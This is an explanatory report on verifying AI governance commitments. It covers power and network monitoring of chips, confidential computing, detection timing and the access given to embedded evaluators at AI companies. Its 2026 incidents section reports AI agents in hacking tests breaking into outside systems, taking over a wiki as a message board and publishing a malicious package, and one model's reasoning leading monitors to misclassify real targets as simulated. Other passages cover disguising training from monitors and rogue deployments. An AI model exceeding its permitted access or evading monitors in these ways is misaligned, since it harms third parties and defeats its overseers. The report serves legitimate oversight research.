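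The verifier can look for such failures by running known training and checking that the monitor flags it. In this test, the working monitor flagged all the training, and the one with the wrong alarm level flagged 0.17 percent. But a monitor may pass this test and still miss training that is mixed with declared work, so Kimpson recommends using test cases that closely resemble permitted work. The verifier should also witness the recordings and repeat them on several days. In a rough check, a monitor that relied on recordings from a single session flagged 29 percent of the same kind of declared work on other days.

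Kimpson's experiment is also a rare independent test of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers. Their published version that was trained on examples of disguised training found the hidden training in Kimpson's recordings, but it also labelled all the prompt reading as training. Their version without those examples mislabelled only 2.4 percent of the prompt reading but completely missed the most difficult case of hidden training. A classifier's accuracy in one study is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on kinds of work it was not trained on.

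An alarm from Kimpson's monitor shows only that the chip's activity differs from what was declared. During undeclared work unrelated to AI, the monitor's alarm was on 99.8 percent of the time. A classifier trained on the same chip to recognise training did not flag this work. Both results were correct, since the work was undeclared but was not training. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every update and so changed no model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which is a reason to investigate but may have an innocent explanation.

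The experiment used one small model on one chip, and none of the disguises was designed to defeat this monitor. A commercial provider runs many models, and the verifier would need a recording of every kind of work the provider declares. Kimpson did not test how difficult that would be.

### From network traffic to the model itself

The amount and timing of network traffic show which chips are working together. Rahman and Tajdari tried four ways of hiding training that was spread over several chips in one server, and detected at least 99.6 percent of it. They think this training was easier to detect than training on a single chip partly because chips leave additional signs when they exchange results.

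The content of the traffic can also show what the chips are calculating. In one approach that Baker and colleagues describe, a network tap inspected by both sides copies the data passing between chips, and the verifier checks it against the declared work. Some taps could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment next to the chips. Proving from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared job and nothing else is still an open research problem. A job small enough for a single chip might send very little data over the network.

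Logged code and data are the most direct evidence of whether training obeyed many kinds of rule. If an agreement forbids training on certain biological data, for example, a run that uses the data might have the same power draw and network traffic as one that doesn't. The verifier has to examine the logged data to tell them apart, and then confirm, for instance by re-execution, that the developer trained on what it logged. Baker and colleagues point out that much of this work is the same for any such rule. Once the verifier knows which models, data and code the developer used, it can run whatever tests the rule requires.

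Access to the finished model can help verify a rule about dangerous abilities, but the verifier has to know that it is the right model. A hash of the weights, recorded in advance, can confirm that the model under test is the one the developer declared. The verifier must also confirm that the chips serving customers use the same weights.

### Testing records without revealing them

Code, data and weights are the most informative evidence, but they are also what developers have the strongest reasons to keep secret. A computer could examine them and report to the verifier only whether they pass. Cloud companies already offer something similar called confidential computing, which uses the trusted execution environments described in the previous section. The processor signs a statement identifying the program it ran.

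Customers of such a service have to trust the company that made the processor. Rival states may not be willing to do that. In verifiable confidential computing, both sides must be able to check the hardware and the program for themselves. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware in developers' data centres, together with a separate data centre that both sides have inspected. A check might work like this:

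1. The two sides agree on a test program. Each inspects its code to make sure that it performs the right test and doesn't leak secrets.
2. While the developer's chips are working, the verification hardware makes cryptographic commitments to the code, data and results.
3. The developer later sends the full records, in encrypted form, to the data centre that both sides have inspected.
4. A processor there proves that it is running the agreed program. Only then does it receive the key to the records, which it compares with the commitments.
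5. The program carries out the test. It might re-run parts of the training, add up the compute, search the data for forbidden material or put questions to the model.
6. The processor releases the agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail", and erases everything else.

In this way, the verifier could learn that a run used less than 10^25 FLOP and none of the forbidden data, without seeing the model's design. But if it can ask as many questions as it likes, it can work out secrets even from short answers. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million. The agreement therefore has to limit the tests as well as the form of the answers.

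Some tests also lose their value if the developer knows them in advance. This makes the first step harder, because the developer has to let a program with hidden questions examine its model. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the tests secret but making the infrastructure open to inspection. The developer could then confirm, without seeing the questions, that only a score leaves the processor.

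No complete system of this kind exists. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could do so after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues list several missing pieces. Inspectors need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design, because a hidden circuit could leak the key or sign a false statement. Chipmakers would have to adopt security features that both sides had examined closely, and operators might have to replace chips that lack them. The two sides would also need small computing centres that they could guard jointly. Even with secure hardware, researchers still have to find ways to detect code or data designed to pass a partial re-run while hiding a violation.

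Another cryptographic method, the zero-knowledge proof, can show that a statement about a calculation is true without revealing the calculation. It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted processor. But a valid proof is not enough by itself. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* cites research in which a "hollow" model could pass such proofs of inference with little computation.

### Adding layers or going deeper

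Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on a literature review and 18 interviews with experts. Three are technical: security features in the chips, network taps, and physical sensors combined with re-execution on trusted computers. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance without the others. A violation would then go unnoticed only if every layer failed.

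Security features in chips might eventually leave the least room for error, but they pose severe security problems. Devices outside the chips are better suited to hardware that is already in use. States could start using whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but it is uncertain how well these would work.

How much a second layer helps depends partly on how the verifier combines the results. Suppose two independent sensors each detect 90 percent of violations and have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the verifier investigates when either sensor raises an alarm, it detects 99 percent of violations, but the false-alarm rate rises to about 2 percent. If it investigates only when both do, the false-alarm rate falls to 0.01 percent, but it detects only 81 percent of violations. Requiring both alarms makes more sense before a public accusation than before a routine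 question to the operator.

Those figures assume that the sensors fail independently, but a facility meter and a probe on a chip both respond to electric current, so one disguise might fool both. Gargiulo and Kulp did not test their probe against the disguise that worked best on the simulated facility meter, so it is unclear how much protection the two sensors would give together. Human sources are more likely to fail independently of the sensors, because an engineer who helped disguise a training run knows about it even if the power readings look normal.

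Extra sensors cannot replace deeper access if none of them measures what the rule covers. For example, adding power meters would not reveal which data a model was trained on. To check a rule about training data, a verifier would do better to examine the code and data of a few randomly chosen training runs than to buy more meters. It could still use meters on the remaining chips to look for undeclared training.

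Each layer also creates another way for information to leak or for someone to misuse the system. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power. They would limit monitoring to large-scale computing. If a verification device can also shut chips down, they would require several parties to approve its use.

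## How soon a violation must be detected

A verifier can have the right sensors and records and still learn of a violation too late to do anything about it. How late is too late depends on breakout time, the time from the start of a violation to the point where the violator gains its benefit. For a forbidden training run, this is roughly the time until the model is good enough to use. To keep the violator from gaining the benefit, others need

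detection delay + response time < breakout time

The nuclear agency's timeliness goals follow similar reasoning. Response time covers everything between the first alarm and an effective countermeasure. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment for the START nuclear arms treaty. The assessment distinguished between collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

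The run of 10^26 FLOP takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. If confirming an alarm and getting the chips switched off takes ten days, the verifier has to detect the run by day 19 to stop it before it finishes. Even that may be too late, because developers save intermediate copies of the weights, and a run stopped on day 25 leaves behind a model with most of its training. An agreement can give the verifier more time by making the violation slower. With only 20,000 chips, the same run takes 145 days, and the verifier has until day 135 to detect it.

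The deadline can also get shorter during a pause. In Gan's example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months ahead. If the country behind secretly resumed on the first day, it would take 12 months to reach the level where the leader stopped. Because both countries' computing power doubles every six months during the pause, catching up would take 8.6 months if the violation began after one year, and 5.7 months if it began after two. A verifier that needed ten months to detect the violation would catch it in time if it began on the first day, but not if it began a year later.

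These figures come from a scenario, and they depend on what counts as the benefit of cheating. In the same model, a follower that cheats from the first day of a three-year pause overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first after restarting. The breakout time is 12 months only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because it lets the follower use its stronger models before the leader catches up.

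### From the act to enforcement

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments: the act, the commitment to a record of it, the check, and the enforcement. The gaps between them matter for different reasons. Suppose a developer starts the 29-day run on the first day of a quarter and sends the verifier hashes of its logs every night. The verifier checks them on day 90, and sanctions follow on day 120.

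Because the developer sent hashes of its records each night, it can't rewrite them undetected before the check. If it had sent the hashes only on day 90, it would have had three months to construct a false but consistent log. The delay before the commitment therefore affects how far the verifier can trust the record. Whether anyone can still prevent the harm depends on the later delays. In this example, the forbidden model has existed for two months by the time of the check.

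Checks can be delayed for technical or political reasons. Harack and colleagues say that checking rules on inference while the chips are answering users may not be feasible at scale. Politically, both sides may prefer to wait and run the checks at a specialised facility they trust instead of on the developer's own hardware.

An agreement can also require the check to come before the act, as it does with licensed chips. If a data centre uses keys from both sides to encrypt everything that leaves it, the verifier could withhold its key until a new model passes the check. Until then, the developer couldn't take the model elsewhere, but could still train it and use it inside the data centre.

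### Visits at random times

Inspectors who come at random times can catch a run in progress. If a visit is equally likely at every moment, however recent the last one was, and inspectors always recognise the violation, then

chance of a visit during the run = 1 − e^(−T/g)

where T is the length of the run and g is the average gap between visits. For a 29-day run, an average of one visit every 30 days gives a 62 percent chance. One visit a week gives 98 percent. If the verifier needs ten days to respond, only visits in the first 19 days count, and the chances fall to 47 and 93 percent.

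For a 95 percent chance of a visit during the run, the average gap between visits must be about a third of the run's length. The table applies this to a developer with 100,000 chips.

| Size of forbidden run | Time on all the chips | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 FLOP | 29 days | 10 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 289 days | 3 months |

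Human inspectors could manage the last two rows. The first two call for equipment that stays in the building.

The timing of inspections must also be unpredictable. If inspectors came every 30 days, the developer could start the run the morning after one visit and finish before the next. Promising one visit on a random day of each month has a similar weakness. If two consecutive months each have 30 days and the first visit falls on the 3rd, the developer can carry out the run from the 4th to the 2nd of the next month. The chance that the second visit falls on one of the first two days of its month is only about 7 percent.

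If the number of inspections is fixed, a developer can count them and work out when none are left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses models in which a verifier spreads a limited number of visits over a larger number of periods while the other side keeps count. In the simplest case there is one visit and two periods. If the verifier uses the visit in the first period, the other side can safely violate in the second. If the verifier saves the visit, the other side knows that inspectors will come in the second period and complies. Suppose that, for the other side, an undetected violation is worth 1, getting caught costs 1, and compliance is worth 0. If the verifier visits in the first period with probability p, violating at once is worth 1 − 2p on average and waiting is worth p. The verifier does best by making these equal, which means setting p to one-third, and the other side can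 still expect to gain one-third.

Deterrence can require fewer visits than prevention. With the payoffs that Gan assumes, a 32 percent chance of detection within the 12-month window is enough to make cheating unattractive. That corresponds to one finding every 31 months on average. But a country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of succeeding. To reduce that chance to 5 percent, monitoring would have to produce a finding every four months on average at the start of the pause, and every 1.9 months after two years.

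Visits are very unlikely to catch a theft of model weights in progress. If copying takes 13 minutes, a verifier who comes once a week on average has about one chance in 750 of arriving during the transfer. Even an instant alarm would leave people little time to act. The verifier therefore has to rely on equipment that blocks suspicious transfers automatically, or on preventive measures such as slow links and encryption.

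### What each kind of checking can stop

A visit can also uncover a violation that has already ended, if it left traces. The chances above apply only to catching a violation in progress.

| | What it can stop | What it can only establish afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | Runs that last for days or weeks; a transfer of a few minutes only if the equipment blocks it automatically | What an unusual signal meant, if the sensor shows little about the work |
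| Periodic inspection | Violations that last longer than the typical gap between visits | Shorter violations that left traces |
| Later audit of sealed records | Further use of a forbidden model, and repeat violations | What the recorded work was, in as much detail as the records allow |

Continuous monitoring can be fast enough even if it doesn't detect a violation immediately. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a power meter detected 87 percent of the best-disguised training runs within a day, which is only 3 percent of a 29-day run. An audit of sealed records can examine the work in much more depth, but it can't undo a completed run.

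Harack and colleagues describe a way to combine them to check a data centre's hardware. Inspectors would work there intensively at first. They would later return at random times, and also when the verifier demanded a challenge inspection or the operator wanted to change the equipment. Between visits, cameras, radar and acoustic sensors could detect tampering without observing what the chips compute.

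### Why a developer may prefer delay

A developer can protect its secrets by giving the verifier sealed evidence now and opening it once the secrets are out of date. A year's wait might protect a training method, but it is more than twelve times as long as the 29-day run. One solution is to start shallow monitoring immediately, since a power meter reveals little about the method, and delay only the detailed audit.

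Harack and colleagues add that both sides might prefer quicker checks because these make cooperation more robust when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose each of two parties gains 3 a month while both comply. A party that cheats gains 5 a month until the other finds out, after which the agreement collapses and both get 1 a month. Each month there is also a 5 percent chance that their dealings end for an unrelated reason, so later rewards count for less. If detection takes k months, compliance is at least as good as cheating when

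0.95^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Cheating is worthwhile only if it can stay hidden for at least 14 months. If there is a 20 percent chance each month that cooperation will end for unrelated reasons, a four-month detection delay is enough to make cheating worthwhile. Faster detection helps deter cheating because the cheater enjoys the extra gain for less time and loses the benefits of cooperation sooner. The argument fails if the cheater can gain a decisive advantage before anyone notices, because it then no longer needs the other side's cooperation.

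### How long discovery took in 2026

In 2026, AI companies discovered that some of their agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of the agents' hacking ability. The companies had not intended this, so the incidents differ from deliberate violations, but they show how long developers took to notice forbidden activity in their own tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic assessment.

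| Incident | Agents reached outside systems | Company found out | Company told those affected | Company told the public | Delay before discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Internet from 8 July; breach 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 11 days from internet access to alert |
| Anthropic: first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one of the three organisations | 30 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
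| Anthropic: fourth incident | January | August | Before publication | After 31 August | 6 to 8 months |

OpenAI took much longer to detect the activity than to respond to the decisive alert. Its staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert of 19 July, but the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion sooner. It ended the attack two days after detection, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

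OpenAI had also seen earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent exchanging messages with other agents and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the compromised server offline. It resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight (UTC). OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Monitoring shortens the delay only if someone understands what it detects and has the authority to act on it.

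Stored records let a developer search for incidents after the fact, but the search can be incomplete. Anthropic's logs had held evidence of its earliest incident since January, but the company began searching only after OpenAI's disclosure. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. That search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, used its Claude model to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

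The attacks were quick. Anthropic says each run in its four incidents took 10 to 34 hours of active work. An inspector who came once a week on average would have had a 6 to 18 percent chance of arriving during such a run. In one incident, the model uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of programs. PyPI's automatic security system removed it after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

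Automatic monitoring might have prevented much of this. Both companies had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Anthropic later tested new monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen, and these reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Its new monitors for reviewing transcripts afterwards missed the PyPI attack, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify its targets as simulated. Anthropic ran these tests itself, on behaviour it already knew about.

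Within days of identifying these incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic told the organisations they could reach. Other disclosures took longer. OpenAI's agents also took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company stayed quiet about it for weeks. It later filed a report with EU regulators (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website*, 2026). Independent researchers then identified at least 12 more websites reached by agents that OpenAI had apparently built (Nolan, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, 2026). Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a weakness at another company, but *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (ComplexDiscovery) notes that Meta had not released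 a full report.

The table probably understates typical delays because it includes only incidents that someone eventually discovered. A developer cheating on purpose would also try to keep its activity out of the logs and would have no reason to tell anyone about it.

Annual audits would be slow compared with most of these delays. If an auditor comes on the same date each year and a violation starts at a random time, the next audit will be six months away on average, and up to a year away. The delay in Anthropic's fourth incident was similar. That incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and by the time Anthropic found it, the company had introduced Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and Opus 5. An annual audit may therefore examine models that the developer has since replaced. It is better suited to checking practices that outlast a single model, such as whether the company reads its logs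 and who can stop a test.

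## Scope and access for auditors inside AI companies

To find out whether staff read the logs and who can stop a test, someone has to read the company's internal records and talk to the people involved. Sensors on chips can't provide this information because it concerns people and procedures.

Financial auditors have done this sort of work for over a century. They examine a private organisation from the inside, rely heavily on records it produced, and report to outsiders who can't see those records. Their profession has had to define how large an error must be to matter, how sure the auditor must be, and what to do when the client withholds something.

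### Materiality, assurance and limits on scope

An error in a company's accounts is material if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on them. Auditors often start with a rule of thumb for the threshold, such as 5 percent of pre-tax profit. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $200 million, that is $10 million, so a missing $50,000 would not normally affect the auditor's opinion. Auditors plan their tests around a lower figure, perhaps $7 million, because several undetected errors might together exceed $10 million.

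Nuclear inspectors use the IAEA's "significant quantity", 8 kg for plutonium, to judge how much missing plutonium matters, but AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent for safety commitments. If a developer promised to test every new model for dangerous abilities but tested only 39 out of 40, the gap might be trivial or serious, depending on whether the untested one was a small email-sorting model or the most capable model the developer had ever built. Because the percentage of models tested doesn't capture this difference, an auditor could instead treat a missed test as material whenever the untested model was more capable than those already in use.

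Financial auditors offer two levels of assurance. An annual audit gives reasonable assurance. The auditors test the accounts against outside evidence, for example by counting stock and asking banks to confirm balances, and then state that the accounts are fair in all material respects. They may still be wrong, a risk that textbook examples often set at 5 percent. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly questions to managers and checks that the figures look plausible. The auditors then state only that they have seen nothing to suggest a material error.

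An evaluator at an AI company could give limited assurance after reading the company's safety report and questioning its staff. It would state that it found no sign that the company skipped a required test. Reasonable assurance would mean stating that the company carried out the required tests on every model its policy covered that year. To support that statement, the evaluator would need a complete list of models and the freedom to choose which to examine. It would also have to repeat some tests and compare the test dates with logs that the company couldn't have altered.

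A scope limitation is anything that prevents auditors from getting the evidence they need. If a client won't let them into one warehouse and the goods there could be material, they issue a qualified opinion, which says the accounts are fair except for that stock. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, they give no opinion. International standards also require auditors to turn down work, unless the law obliges them to accept it, if the client's proposed terms would prevent them from reaching an opinion. An AI evaluator could likewise state each limit beside the conclusion it affects. For example, a finding of no attempted sabotage means much less if the evaluator had no access to half the company's models.

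### What each kind of access can support

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access to their models, but the code doesn't specify what that means. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make the term more precise. Each level combines access to the model with information about it. Evaluators also need enough time, and what they get has ranged from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

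The first level (AL1) is black-box access, in which evaluators can send the model questions and read its answers. AL2 is grey-box access, which also includes some of the numbers inside the model, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next word. Log-probabilities let evaluators measure a tendency more precisely than by counting answers, but they can also help someone work out the model's size and design. AL3 is white-box access, in which evaluators can fully study the model's internal workings and fine-tune it themselves.

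The table shows what an evaluator could reasonably conclude at each level. The last row goes beyond the taxonomy, which covers tests of dangerous capabilities rather than a company's conduct.

| Access | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AL1: questions and answers, minimal information | "The model has this dangerous ability" | Whether a model that failed the test would succeed with better prompting or fine-tuning |
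| AL2: some internal numbers, substantial information | "The developer's own test results look sound" | Abilities that appear only after fine-tuning |
| AL3: full internal access, comprehensive information | "We tried hard to draw out this ability and could not" | Whether the company followed its own rules while building and using the model |
| Employee-like access to records, systems and staff | "The company kept this commitment during this period" | Whatever staff kept out of the records and didn't mention |

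It is hard to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, just as it is hard to prove that a developer has no hidden chips. If evaluators fail to get instructions for a weapon from a model, the model may be safe, or the evaluators may have needed more time or better tools. Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access makes evaluators less likely to miss a danger. It also makes them less likely to exaggerate one, because they can repeat tests that made a model look more dangerous than it is.

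*Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while staff are using a model internally, long before its release. Many risks depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where it runs. And models can behave differently when they recognise a test. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented the break-in.

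*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), published by the British defence institute RUSI, includes an access–risk matrix. It rates the severity of seven security risks for each of six types of access to a developer's systems. The types of access range from sending queries to using training data and computing infrastructure. The risks include theft of the model, stolen passwords and accounts that still work after the evaluators have left. The ratings help the developer choose protections, such as accounts that expire.

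The matrix can therefore help a developer grant deeper access safely, but it doesn't measure how far outsiders should trust the findings. The ratings are also only indicative. They come from workshops and consultations with 39 experts in a Google-supported project, and they cover private evaluators but not regulators.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, grades audits by how much confidence they provide. Its four AI Assurance Levels, published in January 2026, run from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification that should remain reliable even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

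The top level resembles what rival states would want from a treaty, and it would probably need the sealed logs and trusted hardware that researchers are still developing. An evaluator who works on a company's laptop and reads the company's logs has to trust the company at several points. That may be acceptable for finding honest mistakes, but it gives much weaker evidence that the company isn't deliberately hiding something.

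### What evaluators could see in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that assesses the abilities and risks of AI models, took part in most of the year's closest examinations of AI companies. It worked with Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, on two of them. The table compares six engagements, whose terms appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, and reporting by Reuters. The newsletter thezvi quotes OpenAI's November terms at length.

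| Engagement | Time and staff | Systems and people | Publication | Exclusions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Covered 16 February to 16 March | Most capable internal models with their raw reasoning; company information on internal use and monitoring | Companies could not veto the report but chose which non-public facts it contained | Any company could withdraw without public notice |
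| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on the Hugging Face incident | Three researchers; six days in three visits | Agent transcripts and other internal records; a technical contact at OpenAI | Public report with redactions by OpenAI | A more complete set of transcripts arrived only on the last visit |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, on its monitoring | Two researchers; 21 July to 11 August | Internal code and documents; some technical staff | Broad public summary; the 61-page report went to OpenAI; no right to reveal redactions | Monitoring system as it stood on 21 July; escorts on site |
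| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, announced in October | Office, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have; employees encouraged to share information | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff; four months | Selected models, training data and test results; employees whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; Apollo can explain redactions and limits | Anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods |
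| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety documents; pre-approved researchers | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI | Other parts of OpenAI's safety work |

METR's Frontier Risk Report examined whole companies instead of one model at a time. It assessed whether AI agents working inside them could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents plausibly could start a small one but could not make it hard to shut down. The companies could not veto the report, which gave METR more independence than in some earlier work. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a standard confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff still had to approve the post about it.

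Readers can infer less from the Frontier Risk Report because companies could withdraw without the public being told. If a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings embarrassed it, the public would not have known. METR also admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement. It mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and readers had no agreed threshold for materiality to compare that judgement with.

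The Hugging Face investigation had a narrower subject but even less time. Three people were on site for six days, which is at most 18 person-days, about a third of what the nuclear agency may spend at a single reactor in a year. The researchers had so many records to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, wrote that the agents' output often missed key details or was wrong.

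The original plan allowed only two days. The researchers noticed gaps in the data themselves and then got more transcripts, which suggests that evaluators need to check that records are complete before drawing conclusions from them. METR and Redwood stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. They also said they had worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an accident, and that this influenced how they wrote and redacted the report.

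### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to embed outside evaluators in the company. Its first choice was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Evaluators would be able to watch models during training, talk to employees and "verify that [Anthropic] is keeping its safety commitments", according to the announcement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. This is close to a compliance audit, but the two companies had not yet settled how it would work. They expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years to expand capacity for such evaluations.

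In October, METR became the first to get employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Evaluators can examine that information and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic wants them to hold no shares in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially. METR partly meets the second condition. According to its *Featured Research*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, but companies give it free access to their models.

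Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for its evaluators. In the first, they investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions. In the third, they also get employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, started in the first tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

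Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, whom regulators place inside large banks because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider can. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company concedes the comparison is imperfect. One difference is that a bank can't choose its examiner or decide which files to withhold, whereas Anthropic chose METR and set the excluded categories. Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models because evaluators may also work for competitors, but it says it will generally share details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers who work with Anthropic can't see the embedded team's work.

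METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

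Financial auditors don't publish their working papers either. Investors accept this partly because regulators can inspect the papers and shareholders can sometimes sue the auditor for negligence. Readers of METR's report have to rely mainly on METR's reputation. That is harder here because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. A second evaluator with the same access might have weighed it differently.

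METR had earlier reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the risk report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal tests and a survey of how staff used its models. METR assessed whether the evidence supported Anthropic's claims, but not whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. An evaluator with such a scope can confirm a claim even when the public has little evidence to check it against.

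### OpenAI's four agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Anthropic's pledge on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each assessor gets the part of this access that it and OpenAI agree it needs.

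Apollo's work is based on claims, an approach it had set out in Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and modelled partly on auditing in other industries. The developer makes a specific safety claim, and the evaluator tries to confirm or refute it. At OpenAI there are four:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert human control.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
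- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims need different amounts of coverage. To refute the third, Apollo needs only one clear case of attempted subversion. To confirm it, Apollo would have to know about all internal use in the period, or draw a fair sample from it, and be able to recognise subversion. If OpenAI gives Apollo records from only some models or weeks, the conclusion can apply only to those.

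METR's assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR can sample intermediate versions of the model, records of its behaviour and alerts from the monitors, and it decides what to look for within the run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed something broader. The two have also agreed in principle on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled its scope as of November.

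Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are and what they miss. It hopes to do a second assessment in early 2027, with broader access and lasting about eight weeks. Goodfire, which specialises in the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of them, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing. According to thezvi, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

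thezvi points out that none of these assessments directly examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo may find that a model didn't try to subvert its monitors, but that wouldn't show whether OpenAI had run the tests it promised before letting staff use the model. To verify compliance, an evaluator would have to list the commitments and look for evidence that staff met each one.

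### Who controls the report

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had as recently as 5 October sought strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they understood its models. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports and only redacted confidential information.

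By November the published terms had become more open. Apollo can publish its conclusions even if they are unfavourable, and it can explain how redactions affect them. It calls this right to report the limits of its own work "meta-transparency". METR and Redwood did not have this right during their summer pilot and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

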